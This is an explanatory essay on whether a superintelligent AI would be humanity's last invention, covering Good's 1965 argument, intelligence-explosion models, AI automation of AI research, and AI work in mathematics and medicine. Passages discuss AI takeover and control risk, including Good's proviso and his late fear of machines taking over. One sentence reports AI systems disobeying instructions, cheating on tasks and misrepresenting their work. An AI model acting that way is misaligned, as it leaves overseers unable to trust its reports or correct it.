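# Will ultraintelligent AI be the last invention humanity needs to make?

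## I. J. Good's argument and how others restated it

The last-invention claim is that once people have built a machine far more intelligent than themselves, they no longer need to invent anything, because the machine can do the inventing. It comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked on German ciphers with Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good called such a machine "ultraintelligent"; most later writers say "superintelligence". For decades the claim interested mainly futurists and philosophers. The heads of large AI companies now present parts of it as their business plan or as already under way.

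Good's claim is about who does the inventing. Discussions of it often confuse this with how fast inventions reach the people who could use them. If a machine invented every new drug without human help but patients still waited ten years for each one, the wait would not make Good's claim false.

### The argument of 1965

Good based "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Most of the paper is about the brain, and how networks of neurons might store memories, recall them and represent meaning. The famous argument takes up one paragraph. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any engineer. It could design machines better than itself, which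 could then design even better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, an accelerating growth in machine intelligence that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first machine of this kind would be "the last invention that man need ever make", with the proviso that it had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

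Good's definition already contains much of his conclusion. If a machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and inventing is one of them, then people have little left to contribute once it is running, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows. The explosion is Good's reason for thinking that people would fall further and further behind and have no part in designing later machines. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a machine can be better than any human at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself, or able to do so only by small and shrinking amounts. Good offered no argument against that possibility, and the philosopher David Chalmers later tried to supply the missing premises.

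Another gap is that Good compared the machine with individuals ("any man"), whereas most modern inventions come from large numbers of people who divide the work and correct each other. A machine could outperform each person without being able to replace the whole group. Building many copies of the machine might close the gap, but Good did not discuss this possibility.

Good addressed two objections of his day. In one science fiction story, a machine refused to design its successor because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment. The British scientist B. V. Bowden raised the other objection on television in 1962, when he said there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect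 would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could have ultraintelligence for about double the cost. He gave no calculation for this guess, which is important because it implies that very little separates a machine as clever as a person from one far cleverer than any person.

Good was just as playful in estimating what the machine would be worth. Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100 billion pounds or more. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", but added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

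Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen. His description of the machine has held up much better. He expected a very large artificial neural network (a web of simple connected units that imitates the brain's neurons) that would be good at language and would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Until then, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. But he did not think imagination would always be exclusive to people, noting that much of what looks like imagination in an amateur chess player is routine for a master.

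### The proviso, and Good's change of mind

Good's paper opens with a sentence much more urgent than the famous paragraph: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, points out that people who quote Good almost always leave out both this sentence and the proviso. Without them, Good reads like a technological optimist rather than someone who thought humanity was in serious trouble and was proposing a dangerous remedy. Barrat connects this to the Cold War and to Good's time at Bletchley Park, where early computing machines had helped defeat a mortal enemy.

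Good was partly to blame for the shortened quotation. He repeated the last-invention claim in the conclusions of his paper, this time as a forecast, and left out the proviso.

Good's proviso requires the machine to be docile enough to *tell* people how to control it, rather than requiring people to know how already. This is strange, because people would have to trust the machine's advice on control before they had any control over it. If the machine were not docile, people would need at least one more invention, a way of restraining it, and would have to devise it against an opponent that outthinks them.

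Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had put the condition differently. He wrote that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer have to work, and that the result could be utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He thus wanted the machines to have the right goals from the start, rather than the obedience and good advice he asked for in 1965.

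Late in life Good lost his confidence that things would go well. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, and published the key passage. In it Good recalled his opening sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He reasoned that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he thought people were lemmings.

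These few lines come from an unread biographical note, and "suspects" is a hedge, but the words are Good's own. He still expected machines to overtake people through the mechanism he described in 1965, but he no longer hoped that rival countries would build them carefully enough for his proviso to hold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation organisation METR in October 2026. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition not have those limits, so their estimate offers little support for Good's proviso.

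### What the claim requires

Good wrote that people *need* not invent again, which is weaker than saying that they *will* not. People still play chess although computers beat them at it, and they might go on inventing for pleasure, out of pride, or because they do not trust ultraintelligent machines. Their inventions would refute Good's claim only if they included something that people wanted and that the machines could not have produced without human ideas.

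The stronger wording would also come true if the machines wiped out humanity, because the first of them would then be the last thing people ever invented, whether or not people's needs had been met. Barrat's title refers to this outcome, which Good feared in 1998.

Read in Good's weaker sense, the claim requires three things:

1. AI can keep improving AI. A better AI system is itself an invention. If people had to supply the crucial idea for the next one, the first ultraintelligent machine would not be the last invention they needed to make. The improvement does not have to speed up, so this asks for less than an intelligence explosion.
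2. AI can do or direct every step of invention. Good's definition covers intellectual activities only, and inventing something usually also means growing cells, building prototypes or testing a drug on patients. "Direct" matters here. If a technician carries out an experiment that a machine has designed, following the machine's instructions, the machine is still doing the inventing.
3. Human contributions no longer add anything needed. This does not follow from the machine being better at each step. A weaker colleague sometimes catches a stronger one's mistake, and people know things that they have never written down, such as the routines of a factory floor.

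None of the three mentions speed. The claim would still hold if machines took forty years to develop a commercial fusion reactor, provided they did all the thinking while people poured the concrete. If scientists working with AI made discoveries ten times as fast as before but still had to supply one indispensable idea per project, most people's lives would change much more, but the claim would be false. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has listed several things besides intelligence that limit how fast science can go. Most limits of that kind affect how quickly things are invented more than who invents them.

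### Later versions

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's paragraph and added that greater intelligence would make progress much faster, including progress towards still greater intelligence. He linked Good's argument to the word "singularity", meaning the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and older ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge accepted Good's intelligence explosion but argued that such a machine would not remain humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. This removed most of the reassurance from Good's conclusion. In an aside, Vinge wrote that without superhuman minds the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He assumed that human minds could produce more technology than human society could use.

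In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil used long-running exponential trends in computing to predict that the singularity would come in 2045. He saw the intelligence explosion as a continuation of those trends, not as an event set off by a single machine. He also expected people to merge with their machines. If he is right about that, it becomes unclear who Good's sentence about humanity's last invention refers to, because future inventors would be only partly human.

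The best-known version is by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* said that superintelligence *may* be the last invention humans ever need to make. Good had compared his machine only with "any man", and Bostrom filled that gap by suggesting that a superintelligence might do research better than all humans put together. Every other technology would then advance faster. His 2014 book quoted Good's paragraph, including the proviso, and treated control as the central problem. In his 2015 TED talk, he dropped the "may" and stated the claim about machine intelligence flatly. Bloggers had already stretched it further. World of Weird Things' *the last invention we would ever need* (2010) credits Bostrom with the view that a superintelligence would make any further human effort at anything unnecessary. That is closer to what Good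 wrote in 1959 than to the last-invention claim, since most work is not invention.

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google later bought, adopted a version of the idea as its mission, which was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. This version leaves out the intelligence explosion. The second half of the plan could succeed even if people did all the work of building the AI, so it depends far more on the second of the three conditions than on the first. Hassabis has set a high standard for meeting that condition, asking whether a machine can find questions as well as answer them. In interviews in 2025 he proposed giving a system only the physics known around 1900 and seeing whether it could arrive at relativity as Einstein did. He also distinguished between finding a brilliant move in the board game Go, which DeepMind's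 program had done, and inventing a game as good as Go.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out new insights. In November 2026 he told a conference in Abu Dhabi that at the start of the year AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientists, "and now it's mostly smarter than them" (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*). Landymore treats this as marketing, but he concedes that OpenAI's older boast of "PhD-level" intelligence did come true in a way in 2026, when the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

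Even taken at face value, "mostly smarter" falls short of Good's definition, which covers *all* intellectual activities. The difference could be large in practice, because people remain necessary as long as even one step requires them. Altman also said in Abu Dhabi that people should stay in control of the future. He spoke of control as a choice for people to make, whereas Good thought they would need the machine to explain how to keep it.

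In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) cites AI work on long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He borrows Vinge's term but uses it to mean a drastic rise in the pace of science and technology, and he describes AI as augmenting and extending human work as well as automating it. His claim could be true even if human scientists remained indispensable.

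## Whether AI can keep improving AI

Good assumed that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) imagined a chain of AI systems, each built by the one before it and significantly more intelligent than its builder. The chain continues only if every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the argument's most crucial assumption.

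He also described how it might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the machines would keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above where they started.

Chalmers's argument requires only that some ability, such as programming, helps a system build successors with more of that ability. It doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. Other abilities would then improve only as far as they correlate with programming, so AI could become superb at AI research without becoming equally good at every other kind of invention.

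Chalmers gave little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. When he replied in 2012 to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that Turing is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also objected that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad then argued that returns to research usually fall. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity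 of semiconductor research dropped eighteenfold, and chipmakers kept up their usual rate of progress only by using far more labour and money. A single step that is hard to speed up can also limit the whole process. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster.

Thorstad is right that one anecdote cannot support the thesis. But in his chip example, research got harder while the industry paid for more and more human researchers. AI systems that do research are software, so improving AI adds directly to the research workforce. Progress would speed up only if this workforce grew faster than the problems got harder.

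### A simple model of returns

Let A be the quality of AI software and R the total research effort put into it so far. Suppose that A = R^r, so software quality doubles r times each time total effort doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research and supplies effort at a rate equal to A.

Each doubling of A then requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI works twice as fast. The doubling therefore takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

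| r | First four doublings, in months | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Progress keeps slowing but never stops |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | Infinite quality after about 110 months |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Infinite quality after about 41 months |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must break down before those dates. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that frictions usually slow this kind of growth long before the limit and bend it into an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

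In every row of the table, the machines make all the improvements without ideas from people. When r is 0.5, they still do so, but more and more slowly. Diminishing returns are a strong objection to an intelligence explosion, but a much weaker one to the first condition of the last-invention claim, which requires only that AI can keep improving AI.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at past gains in software efficiency and concluded that r is probably above 1. In a later model, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from a rapid slowdown to an explosion.

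*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half.

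The result depends heavily on where in that range r falls. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms have recently become three to six times as efficient each year, doubling in efficiency every five to eight months. If the first doubling takes five months, then in the simple model progress becomes ten times as fast after about 16 months when r is 1.9 and after about 41 months when r is 1.2.

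### Experiments need more than researchers

Estimates of this kind come from a period when AI companies were hiring researchers and buying computer chips at the same time, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from added computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing today's supply might spend most of their time waiting for results.

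In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to measure whether extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. The answer depended on how they modeled experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, extra researchers can largely make up for the shortage. If experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, extra researchers cannot make up for it, and software improvements alone would not produce an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because researchers can already predict some properties of large systems from very small ones, but small experiments may miss things that matter only at the largest scale.

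AI could also get more out of the same number of experiments by choosing better ones. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. AI systems working on their own have also found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than experts did.

These results suggest that AI has some of the judgement that researchers call "taste". But a researcher at an AI company must also decide which problems are worth working on, and may not find out for a year whether the choice was good.

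Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. If r is 2 in the simple model, the sixth doubling takes only about two months, so it would have to come from something other than a new full-length run. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or making training more efficient, but say it is unclear how much either would help.

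Data may be less of a problem for AI research than for other fields. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, but an AI system can change code, run it and see at once whether it works. Experiments in biology are often slower, noisier and more expensive.

These limits all affect the pace. The first condition fails only if people have to keep doing some necessary part of AI research because AI can't. Chan and colleagues found no direct data on which parts those might be. They cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such parts. The model shows what is possible in principle, but it doesn't show whether the last human task in an AI laboratory will be trivial or indispensable.

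### One system or many

If AI research speeds up, the improvements might come from one system or from thousands. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued about this in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange.

Yudkowsky thought that a single project could find a way for its AI to improve itself and quickly outinvent the rest of the world. He argued that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have gone to the Moon, so a modest change in design can have enormous effects. Hanson replied that most ability consists of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge. No single group develops them all, and groups that trade improvements get ahead of those that work alone. He accepted that machines might make growth much faster, but expected much of the world economy to speed up together.

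So far Hanson looks more right about competition, since several companies have AI systems of similar ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that even models anyone can download are not far behind. Yudkowsky looks more right about where ability comes from, since general learning methods have produced much of it. But the most important test of their disagreement is still to come, because neither man had in mind a world in which AI does nearly all of the research.

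The last-invention claim does not depend on one AI system outpacing the rest. People could also have nothing left to invent if thousands of AI systems traded improvements with each other, as Hanson expected.

### Has science already had its explosion?

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, rejected the view of intelligence behind these arguments. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that a mind's potential intelligence depends on its body, surroundings and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would not behave like a human, and most people with extremely high IQs never solve a great problem. He concluded that improving the brain alone would soon stop helping. He added that science already improves itself, because scientists use their discoveries to build better research tools. Yet it has advanced at a roughly steady pace, even though the number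 of scientists has grown enormously.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that scientists' tools have improved while their brains have stayed the same, so the history of science cannot show what would happen if their brains improved too. This is a good answer to Chollet's argument from history. In the simple model, scientific discoveries have never led directly to more and better scientists nearly as fast as better AI software could lead to more and better AI researchers.

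Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to answer. It matters least in AI research, where most of the work happens on computers, and more in sciences that require laboratories or patients. His doubts about an explosion do not extend to whether machines can invent. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that aims to build AI that can make original discoveries and use it to speed up science.

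### How much of the research AI already does

By 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on their own use of AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also reported that AI completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

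The second figure is better evidence about the first condition, because writing code is only part of research, and a person may have had the idea that the code tests. When AI completes work with only high-level supervision, it makes many more of the decisions along the way. Even so, people did or closely supervised about three quarters of the work in August, and they set the direction for the rest. The figures also come from a company that sells AI.

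Outsiders cannot easily check such figures because much of the data exists only inside the companies. Chan and colleagues describe the companies' voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven. They want governments to consider requiring standardised reports to officials and independent auditors on how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving.

The growing share of AI research done by AI does not prove that progress is speeding up. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to start a speed-up, though newer systems are probably getting close. They call the existing evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say it is uncertain how large any speed-up would be and how long it would last.

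AI systems also have clear weaknesses. Chan and colleagues report that they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 still cannot solve some debugging problems in OpenAI's own tests that take experienced people hours or days. Errors like these matter more when AI does the research, because a mistake in one system can pass into the design of the next.

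AI systems can also write machine-learning papers from start to finish. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops accept papers much more readily than the main conferences do, and the team's other two submissions did not score highly enough. But the submissions date from early 2025, so they show that the whole process was already possible then and are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

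### Forecasts and opinions

The best-known forecast of automated AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario describes only one way events might go, and its dates depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

If AI does take over AI research on that schedule, it will have met, or very nearly met, the first condition. Chan and colleagues cite more cautious extrapolations, in which AI can by mid-2028 do research projects that take people months. They consider full automation within the next few years a serious possibility but don't predict it. Many of them work for AI companies or advise on AI policy, although *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity.

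In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about an argument much like Good's. The argument is that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of respondents gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. Their answers do not show how likely they thought it was that AI would ever do nearly all the research.

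In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers for their opinions and the reasons behind them. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

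Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics pointed out that believers choose to work at these companies, which also have investors to impress. The study had 25 volunteers, many of them recruited through personal contacts, so the reasons participants gave are more useful than the percentages.

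Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. In some cases AI predicts more accurately than experts which ideas will work, which weakens that version of the view. One doctoral student had a higher standard in mind, namely ideas that change the direction of a field, which even experts often fail to recognise in advance.

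That makes the disagreement hard to settle with measurements. In July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop at which experts disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. CSET warned that new data might not resolve this, because the experts started from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks that progress comes from many small improvements will see AI's growing share of the work at Anthropic as a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, while someone who thinks it depends on a few great ideas will ask whether AI had any of them.

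## Mathematics and medicine: which steps of invention AI can take over

It is easier in mathematics than in AI research to tell whether a machine has produced a great idea. The hardest open problems are famous, many people have tried to solve them, and a proof either works or doesn't. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, which makes it the easiest test of the second condition, that AI can do or direct every step of invention. Medicine is a much harder test, because a drug has to work in patients.

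### What AI has done in mathematics

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a full year, a sixteenth of the recent pace.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A single counterexample can refute a general statement, and a fast machine might find one by searching, without much insight.

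The wave includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement and a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

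Such results no longer need huge resources. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and in October published results on 372 of them, including some that solve only special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the thinking Alpöge did himself. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song are unusually explicit about AI's role in their paper on minimum spanning trees, the cheapest sets of links that connect every point in a network, such as the towns on a power grid. The paper gives a method computer scientists had wanted for decades, one that finds these trees without making random choices and in time proportional to the size of the network. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas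 for it were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discusses this and other results from that week, including proofs of a 1970s conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation, which Anthropic and OpenAI both released on the same day.

AI can already do some of that work too. Lean checks a proof more reliably than any human referee, although somebody must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's October results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which shows why checking matters.

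Clarifying may be harder. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is out of practical reach. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards a proof, sent her first impressions to her husband, Aaronson, who published them on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what a central part of the proof achieved, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

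Moshkovitz also reported that the proof introduces a new and bizarre kind of code, unlike those specialists had been using. She called it "alien craziness". This is good evidence that AI can supply ideas as well as carry out other people's.

But people had posed all of these problems, many of them decades ago. The results are much weaker evidence that AI can find questions worth asking, which Hassabis considers the harder test. Moshkovitz imagines a future in which mathematics is heavenly for people with vision, because AI can check and carry out their ideas. Still, asking and answering are hard to separate, because proving a hard theorem usually requires coming up with smaller questions and new objects to study. The strange code was an object nobody had thought to define.

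### Do people need to understand the proofs?

In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao published a guest post on his blog by the computer scientist Amit Sahai, titled *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*. Sahai (2026) accepts that AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas and that human mathematicians won't be able to keep up. He still wants many more mathematicians, working in groups that might spend a term or a year trying to understand one set of AI ideas.

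Sahai imagines an AI that designs a fusion power plant on principles no human has thought of, with robots ready to build it. He wants communities of people to understand why the design works and how it might fail before anyone approves construction. An AI could prove mathematical guarantees about the plant, perhaps more reliably than people could, but a theorem applies only to a model of the plant, and people would have to judge whether the model fits reality.

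In this example, the AI has already done the inventing. Sahai includes mathematicians so that people can decide for themselves what to build, and he calls human agency "a value of fundamental importance". His essay therefore supports the view that humanity should value understanding, but it does not show that machines need human ideas. It would count against the last-invention claim only if human reviewers caught dangerous mistakes that other AI systems could not catch. Sahai doesn't argue that they would, and he notes that human involvement does not automatically improve a technical decision.

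The mathematician Loh (2026) argues in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* that people must stay in charge of AI in every field, because no species has ever handed control to a less capable one. This argument supports training experts who can supervise machines, and it bears more on Good's proviso about control than on his claim about invention.

Tao (2026) criticized AI companies in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, where he published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. They objected that the companies were using open problems as a benchmark, to the detriment of mathematics and mathematicians. They also said that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

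In the Nautilus essay *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer defend human science on the ground that it seeks understanding as well as useful solutions. They point out that people still watch marathons even though cars are faster. The comparison works for the pleasure of doing mathematics but less well for its results, because mathematics is cumulative, as djbinder notes. Proving a theorem settles it for good, whereas runners can always hold another race.

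Understanding the results might also be necessary for using them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He was sure that some uses would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas, unless people chose to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. Nothing in the October results suggests that AI could not do both.

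### What slows medicine down

A proof is finished once somebody has checked it. A new drug has to go through cells, animals and people, and no amount of thought makes a patient's disease progress faster. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, asked what would hold back "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he meant millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He listed five limiting factors:

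- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments can delay or block a technology that works.
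- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

All five would hold back human geniuses as much as AI. Clinical trials also require official permission and volunteers, but the people who volunteer are not inventing the drug.

Amodei expected AI to find ways round most of these limits over time, but not the laws of physics. It might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, build better measuring instruments, or help to make trials faster and less bureaucratic. He had in mind a virtual biologist rather than a program for analysing data. It would design experiments and then control robots or tell people how to carry them out, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. Such an AI would meet the second condition even if it never handled the equipment itself.

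He estimated that biology makes about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thought they could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. He argued that a small number of scientists make most of them, often the same people, and that many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

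The CRISPR example is suggestive, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many other curiosities that led nowhere, and a cleverer researcher would still have had to test a large number of them.

Some readers thought Amodei's limit was too low, because he seemed to assume that AI would stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, when it might become far smarter and far more numerous. Such AI could build fast laboratory robots, or enough computing power to simulate what scientists now have to measure. These critics argued that no one could be confident that every bottleneck would withstand so much intellectual effort. Their objection is reasonable for laboratory work, where more and better equipment can speed up many experiments, but weaker for a trial that must follow patients for a year to find out whether they are still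 well.

### A drug and an AI scientist

Rentosertib, a drug for the usually fatal lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows which steps AI has shortened so far. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein called TNIK as a target and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company started in 2019 and had a candidate for further testing by February 2021, after about 18 months. Finding a target and a suitable molecule usually takes several years.

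Clinical testing has moved at a more typical pace. Safety trials in healthy volunteers began in 2022. A trial with 71 patients in China started in 2023, and its results appeared in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually precedes approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

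On that schedule, the drug will have taken ten or eleven years. Even if AI had found the target and the molecule in an afternoon, patients would get the drug only about a year and a half sooner. AI contributed a large part of the invention but sped up only a small part of the process. People made the molecule, tested it and ran the trials, so AI did some of the steps without directing the others.

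Google's co-scientist, announced in February 2025, works on an earlier step, deciding what to test. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Several AI agents then propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and improve the winners. The system proposed existing drugs to try against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose among the proposals, and some of the drugs inhibited leukaemia cells at realistic doses in laboratory tests.

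In another test, the system took two days to propose an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of experiments but had not yet published it. An earlier paper by the team contained part of the answer, which makes the result less impressive. Also, only the experiments had shown that the explanation was right. Google presented the system as a collaborator for scientists, not a replacement.

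Hypotheses of this kind may soon cost very little to produce. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, and they imagine that anyone could run such a tournament for a few dollars. Laboratories would then have far more promising ideas than they could test.

### How much the remaining steps matter

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models how far the slow steps hold back the rest. He divides research into tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. In the model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks, which he calls θ (theta).

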